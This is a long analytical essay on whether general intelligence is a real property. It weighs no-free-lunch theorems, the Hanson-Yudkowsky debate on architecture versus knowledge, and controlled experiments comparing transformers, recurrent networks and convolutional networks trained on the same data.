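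### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", or SAI, as the goal of AI research. An SAI can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to perform useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills, because they think a checklist of skills would never be complete.

They expect specialists to be the way to get there because resources are finite. A system that spreads a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost nothing for each, and will lose to one that concentrates on a few. They find the same pattern in nature, where a species that can live in many habitats is seldom the best adapted to any of them. They also point to negative transfer in machine learning, in which training one network on several tasks makes it worse at some of them because the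 tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. They conclude that protein folding and laundry folding should be handled by different AI systems.

The argument from energy assumes that each task requires separate energy. But a child learns to read once and can then use the skill in law, cookery and chess. If tasks have enough in common, a broad learner may use less energy on each than a specialist does. Goldfeder and colleagues grant that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share a structure, so experiments are needed to determine how much specialisation helps.

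SAI sounds a lot like general intelligence, understood as an ability to learn. Almost anyone who uses the term AGI would apply it to a machine that could adapt to beat people at every task they can do. Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is close to that of the AI researcher François Chollet, who measures intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills. They object to his calling this intelligence general and using human intelligence as the benchmark, but their own definition also starts from the tasks that humans can do.

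The speed of learning also gives no ranking until someone decides which tasks count and how much, the same problem Legg and Hutter had with their weights. Suppose one learner needs an hour to master a new board game and 100 hours for a new language, while another needs 10 hours for either. If games and languages count equally, the first learner averages 50.5 hours and the second 10. If 95% of the tasks are games, the first averages 5.95 hours and becomes the faster of the two. A definition of "useful" would have to settle which tasks count and how much. Goldfeder and colleagues leave utility undefined and consider its exact definition largely separate from their argument, but no one could compare two systems by their measure without one.

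### Intelligences that get in each other's way

Alison Gopnik, a developmental psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, also denies that general intelligence exists, but for a different reason. She argues that there are several kinds of intelligence and that being good at one makes it harder to be good at another. Children explore by trying unlikely ideas and paying attention to things with no obvious use, which makes them good at discovering how the world works but bad at practical tasks such as leaving the house on time. Adults are better at using what they already know to reach a goal. A child who presses every button on a new machine may find a function that an adult in a hurry would miss, but may also break the machine. In old age, people turn more towards caring for the young and teaching them.

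On this view, whether a child or an adult has more general intelligence is a bad question, because each is suited to a different job. AIXI faces a similar conflict between exploring and exploiting what it knows. But a trade-off limits what one mind can do at one time with given resources. One agent can still be better than another at both exploring and exploiting, just as a large new car can be both roomier and faster than a small old one. People also get some of the benefit of all three kinds by passing through them in turn and living in families that contain all of them.

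Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, has compared the idea of general intelligence to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. The comparison suggests that the many abilities of people and machines are real, as burning is, but that it is a mistake to look for one thing behind them all. Chemists gave up phlogiston after careful weighing showed that metals gain weight when they burn and Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain by oxygen. The comparison doesn't supply any such evidence about intelligence, so it illustrates the sceptics' prediction that the idea will be abandoned more than it supports that prediction.

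### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also rely on a mathematical result, which they take to show that no general-purpose learning algorithm works best for every problem. David Wolpert published the best-known version in 1996. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a short proof for classification, the task of assigning labels to inputs.

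A classification problem here is a function that gives every input in a finite set its correct label. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and has to guess the rest. If every possible function is equally likely, then the expected share of wrong guesses on the unseen inputs is

(|Y| − 1) / |Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels, whatever method the learner uses. With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time.

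An example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. Each input has the label 0 or 1, so there are 2^3 = 8 possible functions. A learner is given the labels of A and B and predicts the label of C. The learner "Repeat" predicts that C has the same label as B, and the learner "Switch" predicts the opposite.

| True labels of A, B, C | Repeat's guess for C | Correct? | Switch's guess for C | Correct? |
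|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | no |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | yes | 1 | no |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0 | no | 1 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | no | 0 | yes |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | no |

Each learner is right in four cases out of eight, and no method could do better. Once a learner has seen the labels of A and B, two functions remain, one that labels C as 0 and one that labels it as 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other. The same counting works for any number of inputs. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) uses functions whose inputs and outputs are the whole numbers from 0 to 18. If a learner observes that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, about 288 quintillion functions still fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible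 outputs for 0.

Another form of the result involves no averaging. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) describes it as the claim that every learner fails at some task at which another learner succeeds. For example, Repeat fails on 0, 0, 1, while a learner that always guesses 1 gets it right. Like Leike and Hutter's result about agents, this form rules out a learner that is best at everything, but not one that succeeds at almost every task that matters.

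### Learning in a world with structure

Repeat and Switch can score differently when some functions are more common than others. If only the two constant functions (0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1) ever occur, Repeat scores 100% and Switch scores 0%. Repeat still has an advantage when the other functions sometimes occur. If the two constant functions each occur 30% of the time and the other six share the remaining 40% equally, Repeat is right about 73% of the time, because it always succeeds on the constant functions and on a third of the others.

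So the theorem rules out success across all logically possible problems, but leaves open how well one learner could do across the problems the world actually contains. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate how strange the assumption of equal likelihood is: it implies that after people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, the sky is just as likely to be green as blue tomorrow. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) concludes that general intelligence would be "essentially futile" in a world without structure, which is contrary to everyone's experience.

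In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) tried to identify what real problems have in common. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, written K in Legg and Hutter's formula. A very short program can produce a million 1s in a row, but almost certainly no short program can produce the results of a million coin tosses. Nearly all possible data are like the coin tosses. At most one string in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself, and this limit halves with each further bit. Assuming that all datasets are equally likely therefore means assuming that almost all of them are noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Goldblum and colleagues found that they could compress the labels in real datasets well below the size random labels would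 need.

Goldblum and colleagues then looked for a matching preference for simple functions in neural networks. In one experiment they took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into a small picture with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on the pictures. The networks predicted well, even though they are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, and in these pictures they were not. The researchers calculated that a preference for simple functions could account for nearly all of this success.

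In another experiment they gave GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, number sequences generated by arithmetic formulas. For example, multiplying each position *i*, counting from 0, by *i* + 2 gives 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that the model gave to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it. Even untrained language models with random parameters favoured simple sequences over complex ones, which suggests that part of the preference comes from the architecture and not from the data.

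Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building models for the real world, and that a single flexible learner with a mild preference for simplicity can handle many kinds of problem. Their evidence supports only limited breadth, however. They note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, fail at some simple recursive problems, in which a procedure calls itself. A preference that suits many datasets may still miss short programs that take a long time to run.

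The theorem doesn't give specialists an advantage either. A learner that handles only photographs also scores 50% on average if all ways of labelling the photographs with two labels are equally likely. It does better only because real labels follow patterns, and a broad learner can use patterns too. Goldfeder and colleagues are right that an algorithm does well by fitting its problems, but the theorem can't show whether the problems that matter are alike enough for one learner to fit most of them.

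Ebtekar and colleagues are less willing to set the theorem aside. They argue that the past success of simple explanations doesn't justify expecting them to work in future, because generalising from past problems to new ones is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in an infinite population computes one function on the numbers 0 to 18. Each day a number comes up, and only the creatures that return that same number survive. If the population starts with all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on a new number on the fourth, because selection has removed those that failed on the earlier numbers but left the rest as varied as ever on all the others.

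Evolution therefore needs an uneven start, and Ebtekar and colleagues think nature provides one because molecules more easily arrange themselves into devices that compute simple functions than complex ones. Simplicity depends on the choice of language, as Legg and Hutter's measure does, so Ebtekar and colleagues propose accessibility instead. Something is more accessible to a person if the information they already have allows a shorter description of it. The text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "Text of Hamlet" are enough for an actor who knows the play by heart. Their ideal learner considers all programs and prefers the more accessible ones. They prove that another method can predict better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

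No computer can run this ideal learner in full, but the proof helps explain the advantage specialists have over generalists. A specialist starts with information that a person or evolution built into it. This advantage can be large when data are scarce, because a general learner would have to get that information from experience.

The philosophical question of what justifies any such bias remains. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning (2022)* notes that anyone defending the idea of a successful generic learner apparently has to assume a world whose structure suits it. The paper also discusses the philosopher Samir Okasha's proposal that no single principle underlies all learning from experience, and that each inference relies on its own local assumption about its subject. If Okasha is right, a learner could still be broad, but it would need many local assumptions instead of one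 general one.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

If success depends on which problems occur, perhaps generality is a relation between a system and its tasks rather than a property of the system. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) makes this claim formally. Under its definition, a system counts as an AGI only relative to a family of tasks, a distribution of how often each task occurs, a way of scoring performance, and limits on resources such as computing power and time. The system must meet several conditions under that distribution, including breadth, adaptation and transfer.

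Majumdar's theorem that generality is relative has a short proof. It uses an agent that does well at one task and badly at another, with the pass mark set between the two scores. The agent passes under a distribution containing only the first task and fails under one containing only the second. A verdict can therefore depend on the tasks, but a distribution with only one task, such as chess, doesn't test breadth. The proof is little evidence about whether verdicts would differ between two large and varied sets of tasks, which is the case people care about.

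He also argues that generality is fragile, since "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy it, but his proof requires a change larger than the failure rate that the definition permits. If a system may fail at up to 5% of tasks and currently fails at none, it would lose its status only if more than 5% of the tasks were replaced with ones it can't do. If it already failed at 4%, replacing a little over 1% would be enough. A system near the limit is fragile in this way, but so is anything that barely meets a threshold.

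It is still reasonable to ask people who call a system general to say over which tasks. Majumdar holds that claims about AGI with no stated distribution are undefined, not false, and his framework allows a system to be an AGI relative to a broad distribution. He doesn't conclude that general intelligence is unreal. Many real properties are relative in this way. A plant is hardy only relative to a range of climates, yet gardeners can truthfully call one plant hardier than another when it survives nearly everywhere the other does and in many colder places too.

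### How much of the dispute is about a word

Hassabis replied, with Elon Musk's endorsement, that general intelligence need not be universal. Goldfeder and colleagues deny confusing the two kinds of intelligence and argue that people have neither. They say that even if the brain is roughly a Turing machine, which they don't think is obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

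Humans can handle only a tiny share of all possible functions, but this doesn't separate general minds from specialised ones, because the same is true of any finite system, including an SAI. There are too many functions, and almost all of them are noise. Even a machine that could learn every pattern in nature would fail to learn nearly all possible functions. LeCun's scrambled nerve example is a much better argument than his count of functions, because it describes a problem with real structure that a human brain would supposedly fail to learn.

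Goldfeder and colleagues respond to the charge that they are only arguing about semantics by saying that semantics matter a great deal when a field is choosing its goal. They worry that researchers who believe humans are general will settle for imitating humans and overlook useful things that humans can't do. This reason to avoid the word "general" would hold even if humans did have general intelligence, because a machine could still be worth building to do things people can't.

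The two sides disagree less about the facts than their language suggests. Hassabis accepts that finite systems have to specialise to some extent, and Goldfeder and colleagues credit people with an "incredible ability to adapt". Both agree that people are worse than machines at chess. They disagree about how much people can learn beyond what evolution prepared them for. Hassabis points to the fact that people could invent chess, and Goldfeder and colleagues to how badly people play it. Recording which new, well-structured problems people can learn, and how quickly, would provide better evidence than either observation.

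They may also differ over how much performance a system loses by being broad. Goldfeder and colleagues predict that a system that both predicts how proteins fold and folds laundry will not match a specialist at the protein task, which engineers can test. But they make an exception for systems that specialise internally, for instance by sending each task to a different part of the network. Someone who judges a system by what it can do would call such a machine general, while Goldfeder and colleagues would call it a set of specialists because its parts are specialised.

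## The case that data and curriculum matter more than architecture

Goldfeder and colleagues argue mainly about which kind of system to build. Other researchers think this choice matters less than what the system learns from. Their position comes in three versions:

- The convergence claim is that once an architecture is good enough, swapping it for another changes how much data and computing the system needs, but not what it ends up learning.
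- The breadth claim is that a system has broad abilities because its training material was broad.
- The curriculum claim is that even a very general learner achieves little unless its experience comes in a suitable selection and order.

The convergence claim is the strongest, because it implies that architecture affects only cost. Someone could accept the breadth claim and still think that two architectures would learn different things from the same broad data. If all three claims are true, a system's generality comes largely from its data and curriculum.

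### Representing a rule and finding it

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's point about neural networks and computable functions mostly concerns whether some setting of a network's parameters would produce a given function. Finding that setting from a limited number of examples can be far harder.

Imagine a lamp wired to a panel of 100 switches. The lamp lights when an odd number of ten particular switches are on, and the other 90 do nothing. A learner sees random settings of the panel and whether each one lights the lamp, and has to work out the rule.

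A network could represent this rule, or any other, by using a separate unit to store the answer for each possible setting. But it would need 2^100 units, or about 10^30, and each example would teach it only the answer for the setting shown. A network of eleven units can also represent the rule, with ten to count how many of the important switches are on and one to turn the count into an answer. The hard part is finding the ten switches that matter, because there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten from 100. Someone who has found nine of them will still predict the lamp correctly only half the time, no better than someone who has found none, because the missing switch is on in half the settings and reverses the answer whenever it is. A training method that improves a network in small steps therefore gets almost no sign that it is getting closer to the right ten.

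A teacher could make the problem easy by first wiring the lamp to one of the ten switches, letting the learner find it, then adding a second, and so on. Only one switch is new at each stage, so the learner has to consider at most 100 + 99 + … + 91 = 955 possibilities. If the lessons came in reverse order, the learner would get stuck on the first one, which involves all ten switches.

This example supports the curriculum claim, but only for some learners. A learner built to expect this kind of rule can treat each training example as an equation about which switches matter and solve the equations together. It needs little more than 100 random examples and no teacher. The value of a curriculum therefore depends partly on the learner's inductive bias.

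### Turing's child machine

Alan Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then teaching it, largely to save programming work. He wanted a computer to play his imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. He doubted that this would take more than about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of a thousand digits of program a day, 60 people would need 50 years to write that much, even if they threw nothing away.

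Turing compared a child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If he was right, most of what an adult mind contains comes from outside. But he offered this as a hope, and he thought the machine's initial design still mattered. He expected the first child machines to be disappointing, so experimenters would have to teach one, see how well it learned, and try another, much as evolution tries out mutations. They could work faster than evolution because they could look for the cause of a weakness and fix it. He guessed that teaching the machine would then take about as much work as raising a human child.

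Turing also saw that teaching only by reward and punishment conveys very little, because the pupil can't receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments allows. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in a language as well. He had built one simple child machine and taught it a few things, but his teaching method was too unorthodox for him to call the experiment a success.

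Gopnik takes Turing's idea further. In *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, she writes that across a wide range of species, a longer childhood goes with more intelligent and flexible adults. She thinks childhood gives an animal time to explore before it has to pursue goals. This fits the curriculum claim, since it makes the order of experience important. It is weaker evidence that experience matters more than design, because a species inherits its long childhood along with its brain.

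### A compact algorithm or a great pile of knowledge

Starting in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Much of the debate was about what intelligence consists of. If it is mostly a compact general algorithm, one team might find the missing piece and quickly overtake the others, but if it is mostly accumulated knowledge, or "content", no team could quickly gather enough of it alone.

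Doug Lenat built EURISKO, a program that revised its own methods, and then turned to the Cyc project. In 2008, on Overcoming Bias, the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky, Hanson endorsed Lenat's lesson from EURISKO that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little. A reader who already knows some chemistry, for example, learns more from a chemistry article than a reader who knows none. On this view, programmers had to enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to read and ask questions for itself. Hanson expected that serious AI projects would want to import Cyc's knowledge.

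Yudkowsky thought most of Cyc's knowledge was an illusion. He suggested replacing every English name in a system with a random symbol and seeing what the system could still do. Deep Blue would play chess exactly as before, but he expected Cyc to keep only some simple mathematics and logic. He argued that a stored sentence about cats is knowledge of cats only if the machine can do something with it.

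Yudkowsky's best argument for architecture was the difference between people and chimpanzees. People have built up far more knowledge than chimpanzees, yet a chimpanzee living among people does not become a scientist. The knowledge is there for it to learn, so he concluded that the difference must lie in the learner. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky*, a summary he wrote on Overcoming Bias after a live debate in 2011. He argued that the main human advantage was the ability to accumulate insights through culture, helped by language and free hands, and that culture brings little benefit until a species has enough of it. He added that chimpanzees fail even at simple jobs in human society because most animals refuse orders, including orders they understand.

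Chimpanzees' refusal to follow orders might explain why nobody employs them, but it doesn't explain why they don't learn algebra. Hanson's point about culture is stronger, though it partly supports each side. Some inherited difference must have let people accumulate culture in the first place, but a small one could have been enough.

Hanson's best argument came from the history of invention. He wrote that studies of innovation find that most of its value comes from many small improvements, and that more widely useful improvements are rarer. Intelligence covers nearly every mental task, so a single insight that made a mind much better at all of them would be an extraordinary exception. Yudkowsky could answer that one such insight would be enough. Hanson also observed that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously.

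### What AlphaGo Zero and language models showed

In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Earlier versions used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions, and learned first from the games of human experts. AlphaGo Zero used a single network and no human games. It learned by playing against itself, and surpassed human players after three days. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky took this as evidence against Hanson, because people had spent centuries developing and teaching Go tactics, and a simpler program played better without using any of them.

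Hanson was unimpressed by AlphaGo Zero. Computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list or fitting a line to data, and he saw it as one more. He said that systems that do many different things combine so many tools that the main difficulty is managing the complexity, and he saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last tool needed.

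AlphaGo Zero also fits the argument for data, even though it used no human data. It learned from a huge number of games that it played against itself, with the rules of Go determining who won each one. Its opponent was always about as good as it was, which is close to an ideal curriculum, though nobody designed it. Yudkowsky acknowledged that Go is a closed system that allows this kind of practice. Medicine is not a closed system, because a program can't use a rulebook to find out whether an untried drug would have cured a patient.

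Yudkowsky and Hanson could each cite large language models in support of his view. Yudkowsky has said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needs to start generalising, and that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he himself had argued. In late 2021 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked him about GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Ngo and Yudkowsky recorded that Yudkowsky was not convinced the same design with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many, would match a person after training on 10^13 examples. Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, still held that sudden, broadly useful advances are rare.

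Yudkowsky was right that nobody would have to type in knowledge by hand, as Lenat had thought necessary, and that the leading models would not grow out of Cyc. But developers needed an enormous share of what people have written to train them, which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that "our accumulated skills are crap". A fairly simple learner can still need a great deal of content, so the two men did not have to choose between them.

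### Betker and Morris

James Betker, then at OpenAI, stated the convergence claim in its most extreme form in a blog post, *The “it” in AI models is the dataset* (2023). He had trained many models and found that, given the same data, enough parameters and enough training, image generators built from convolutional networks produced the same images as those built from transformers. It also made no difference whether a model built up an image piece by piece or started with random noise and gradually removed it. He concluded that a model's behaviour is "determined by your dataset, nothing else", and that people who say "ChatGPT" or "Claude" are really referring to a dataset.

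The post contains no measurements, so a reader can't tell how similar the images were or how many exceptions Betker saw. His conclusion is also broader than his evidence, because all of his models used designs that engineers had already found to work. One critic pointed out that a language network built with no way to relate one word to another would perform worse than a transformer, however much text it was trained on.

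In April 2024 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the post on his blog, and Betker then narrowed the claim. He wrote that architecture of course mattered, but that two large networks with the same basic components and the same data often give strikingly similar typical responses. He offered a bet about four language models, all trained until they had the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects. The first pair would be a transformer and a Mamba network (which carries a running summary of the text instead of comparing each word with all earlier ones), both trained on the Pile, a large public collection of varied text. The second pair would both be transformers, one trained on the Pile and the other on Reddit comments. Betker expected the first pair to give nearly identical answers and the second pair to give quite different ones.

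A reader called this circular, since a Mamba network trained to be as good as a transformer will be as good as a transformer. The objection is only partly fair. Two models with equal test scores can still write differently, so Betker could lose his bet. But the bet assumes that both designs can reach the same score, and architecture might matter most in determining whether they can. Typical responses are also a poor guide to breadth, because two models may respond alike to most prompts while only one of them can solve an unfamiliar problem.

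The AI researcher Jack Morris made a historical argument in 2025, in an essay that appeared again as Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. He counts four big advances and matches each with a source of data that people had not used on a large scale before:

| Advance | Morris's date | New source of data |
|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks for images | 2012 | ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs |
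| Transformers and the first large language models | 2017–2018 | Text from the web |
| Training on human feedback | 2022 | People's judgements of which answers are good |
| Reasoning models | 2024 | Programs that can check an answer, such as calculators and compilers |

Morris argues that the methods were mostly old. Researchers had described the main ways of training on rewards by the 1990s, and the measure of error used to train language models goes back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. Without transformers, researchers might have trained some other network on the web. Morris expects the next big advance to also come from new data, perhaps video or robot sensors.

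But the web was already huge before 2017, and compilers had existed for decades. These sources became useful once there was a method that could learn from them at scale, so Morris's history fits the view that architecture and training methods were the bottleneck about as well as it fits his own. He relies on a guess about what would have happened without transformers, which controlled comparisons can partly test.

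Morris does give one such comparison, in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model (the family that includes Mamba) in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as BERT, an early transformer from Google, on the same data. He takes this as a hint that a dataset limits what any model can learn from it. But the limit could equally be one that these two designs share. And the researchers would not have needed hundreds of adjustments if architecture hardly mattered.

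### What the learner contributes

A defender of general intelligence can accept the breadth claim and still object that varied data helps only a system that can learn from it. The General Problem Solver would learn nothing from the whole web, while a transformer trained on it can discuss law and write programs. The ability to learn from such varied material is what Hassabis means by generality, so an appeal to the variety of the material presupposes generality.

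A cause that hardly varies is also easy to underrate. If every driver in a city owned the same model of car, differences in their journey times would come from their routes and their driving, and someone might conclude that the car didn't matter. Most leading language models are transformers, so comparing them with one another will make data look decisive even if the transformer made all of them possible.

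Supporters of the data view can answer that the required generality seems fairly common. If transformers, state-space models and perhaps many other designs can all learn from the web, general learners may be real but not especially scarce, and systems would then differ because of the quality of their training data. This view accepts that general learning ability exists and disputes only whether finding a better general learner is the main task left.

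People's ability to learn from little data is a harder problem for the convergence claim. Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million by the age of 20. A model trained on a trillion words, which is modest by current standards, has read over 4,500 times as much. If a dataset determined what any good learner could get from it, people should have a much poorer command of language than the model, because their dataset is so much smaller.

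One possible answer is that words are a small part of what children learn from, since they also see, hear and handle things. Turing's example of Helen Keller makes sheer quantity of sensation a less convincing explanation. She lost her sight and hearing before she was two, but still got an excellent education through touch. Turing took her case to show that teaching can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions. Her case supports the curriculum claim, because a devoted teacher chose what she learned next and responded to her mistakes. Culture, schooling and the brain's own learning methods probably each account for some of the remaining gap.

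The convergence claim allows architectures to differ in efficiency, so its supporters could say that the brain is just a very efficient one. But if intelligence is measured by the speed of learning, as Legg and Hutter and Chollet measure it, a much more efficient architecture is also much more intelligent.

The boundary between architecture and content isn't clear. Turing remarked in passing that mechanism and writing were "almost synonymous" for his purposes, since both are digits in a store. A language model learns from its training text how to pick up a new task from a prompt. The model acquired this ability as content, but when someone uses the model, the ability works as part of the learner. A newborn's brain is the architecture the child learns with, but it contains information that accumulated over hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Hanson counted innovations in the design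 of human minds as part of humanity's accumulated content, so he classed as content some of what Yudkowsky called architecture.

Defining architecture as whatever is in place before a particular stage of learning begins removes some of the confusion. Researchers can then hold the architecture constant during that stage and vary the data, or the reverse, to see which matters more. The answer may differ from one stage to another.

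### Evidence that would count against each claim

The convergence claim would be doubtful if two large networks of different designs learned from the same data until neither improved, and one could then solve a class of new problems that the other could not. The difference would have to be bigger than the one between two networks of the same design that started from different random parameters. Supporters would also have to say beforehand which designs are good enough to count, or they could dismiss any failure by saying the design wasn't good enough.

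The claim that broad abilities come from varied training data would be damaged most if a network trained only on chess games could then learn law as quickly as one trained on varied text. It would also be weakened if researchers made the training data much more varied while keeping the amount fixed, and the network's abilities became no broader. Successes are harder to interpret because a web-sized collection contains something similar to almost any task, so researchers would need to decide in advance which tasks the data covers.

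Researchers could test whether the order of a curriculum matters by training identical networks on the same material, one in a planned sequence and the other in shuffled order. If both reached the same abilities with the same amount of training, the planned sequence didn't help. That result would be weak evidence if the tasks were easy, since the lamp puzzle suggests that order matters most when a learner gets no credit for being nearly right.

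## Experiments that separate architecture from data

To test the convergence claim, researchers train networks of different designs on the same data and compare what the networks learn. The comparison is fair only if the networks also get the same amount of compute, which engineers count in arithmetic operations called FLOPs. Some of the best-known comparisons come from image recognition.

A vision transformer lacks the convolutional network's built-in assumption that neighbouring points belong together. It cuts the picture into square patches and compares every patch with every other, so it has to learn from data which patches are related. The Google paper *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, compared seven convolutional networks, six transformers and five mixtures of the two, all trained on the same large collection of photographs. The transformers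 needed a quarter to a half as much compute as the convolutional networks to reach the same average score on five sets of test images.

The convolutional networks in that comparison were ResNets, a 2015 design. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) reports that better-designed ones match or outperform transformers of similar size, even after training on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labeled photographs, then briefly on ImageNet, and compared them with the best published transformers.

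| Network | Type | Estimated compute (hours on one core of a Google AI chip) | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120,000 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130,000 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280,000 | 90.45% |

The best convolutional network of this family had reached only 86.8% without the extra photographs, so more data helped far more than changing the architecture would have. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the transformers had trained on an earlier version of the collection with about 3 billion photographs, and Smith and colleagues had to estimate how long the transformers would take on newer chips.

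Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed" network. The claim is testable because they define such a network as one that can represent complicated functions and lets error-correcting signals pass through it without exploding or dying away. But they measured only one skill, naming what is in a photograph, and two networks that are equally good at it may differ in other ways.

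### Language models trained on the same text

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison using language models in *LLMs on the Line*, which resembles Betker's bet about transformers and Mamba networks. They collected more than 6,000 checkpoints (copies of a network saved during training) and measured the loss of each. Loss is a number that is lower when the model predicts text better. They plotted each checkpoint's loss on general text against its loss on the correct answers to test questions from benchmarks such as MMLU.

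A model that improves at predicting general text also improves at the test questions, so its checkpoints lie along a curve. The curve moved a long way when Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data, but it hardly moved when they replaced a transformer of 417 million parameters with a Mamba network of 420 million. So a transformer and a Mamba network that learn from the same data and predict general text equally well will also do about equally well on the test questions. Mayilvahanan and colleagues ask whether current architectures really have different inductive biases.

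*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar result for xLSTM. Like Mamba, xLSTM is a modern recurrent network that carries forward a running summary of the text. When researchers divide a compute budget optimally between network size and training text, xLSTMs and transformers lie close to a single line relating performance to size.

These results fit the convergence claim well, but they don't show how much compute a design needs to reach a given point on the curve. They also rely on average losses, which can hide that one of the networks lacks a skill.

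### Skills that only some designs learn

A purely recurrent network keeps a summary of the text that stays the same size however long the text is. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) proved that a network with a fixed memory cannot copy random strings that contain more information than its memory can hold. They then trained transformers and Mamba networks of about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many training examples as the best recurrent network.

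The recurrent networks had enough memory for this task. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,400 bits of information, and a memory of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers could hold more than 20 times that. The networks had trouble learning to use their memory. The lamp puzzle is hard for the same reason, since a network that can represent a rule may still fail to find it. When Jelassi and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones, the recurrent networks' accuracy fell to zero almost at once, while the transformers' declined gradually.

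They also tested existing language models by putting a phone book in the prompt and asking for one person's number. Pythia, a family of transformers, did much better than Mamba networks of similar size, even though the Mamba networks were better at predicting text from the Pile. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' curves can fail to show this kind of difference.

The weakness persists in much larger networks. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026) reports 64 training runs of networks with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, all on the same collection of web text, using 1 to 2 trillion tokens (words or word fragments). One of the largest runs cost roughly $100,000. At 8 billion parameters, a plain transformer averaged 66.9% on 13 standard benchmarks, and three kinds of recurrent network averaged between 67.3% and 68.0%. On these scores alone, the recurrent networks look at least as good.

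Allen-Zhu then gave each model a passage that stated somebody's year of birth and asked for the year. With no other text between the passage and the question, nearly every answer was right. With 500 tokens of unrelated text between them, the transformers still got at least 99.5% right, but the recurrent networks got between 72% and 98%. With 2,000 tokens, no recurrent network got more than 73%.

In a slightly harder task, the passage gave three people's birth years and said that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The model had to give the birth year of someone in the second group. No model of either design reliably did better than guessing, though the largest transformers partly succeeded when there was no unrelated text. Allen-Zhu recommends adding examples of such reasoning to the training data at an early stage. He didn't test this in these runs, but better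 data is more likely to help with a skill that every design lacks than with one that only the recurrent networks lack.

Transformers have weaknesses of their own. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained small networks to predict the results of short computer programs:

- In one kind of program, a long series of instructions changes the values of a few variables, and the network has to give one of the final values. The recurrent network was almost perfect, but the transformer became much worse as the series grew longer.
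- In another, the network has to return one entry from a long list. The transformer was almost perfect, and the recurrent network got worse with longer lists.
- A third kind combines the two, so that the network must follow the changes to work out which entry to return. Both became worse as the programs grew harder, while a hybrid, with some layers of each type, stayed almost perfect.

All the networks learned from the same kind of examples, so data can't account for the differences. Merrill and colleagues chose these tasks because theory predicted that the designs would differ on them, so the results don't show how often such differences matter in ordinary use. There is some sign of differences in ordinary text, though. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) reports that hybrids predict text better than transformers overall, but that this advantage nearly disappears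 when the next word is part of a long passage repeated from earlier in the text.

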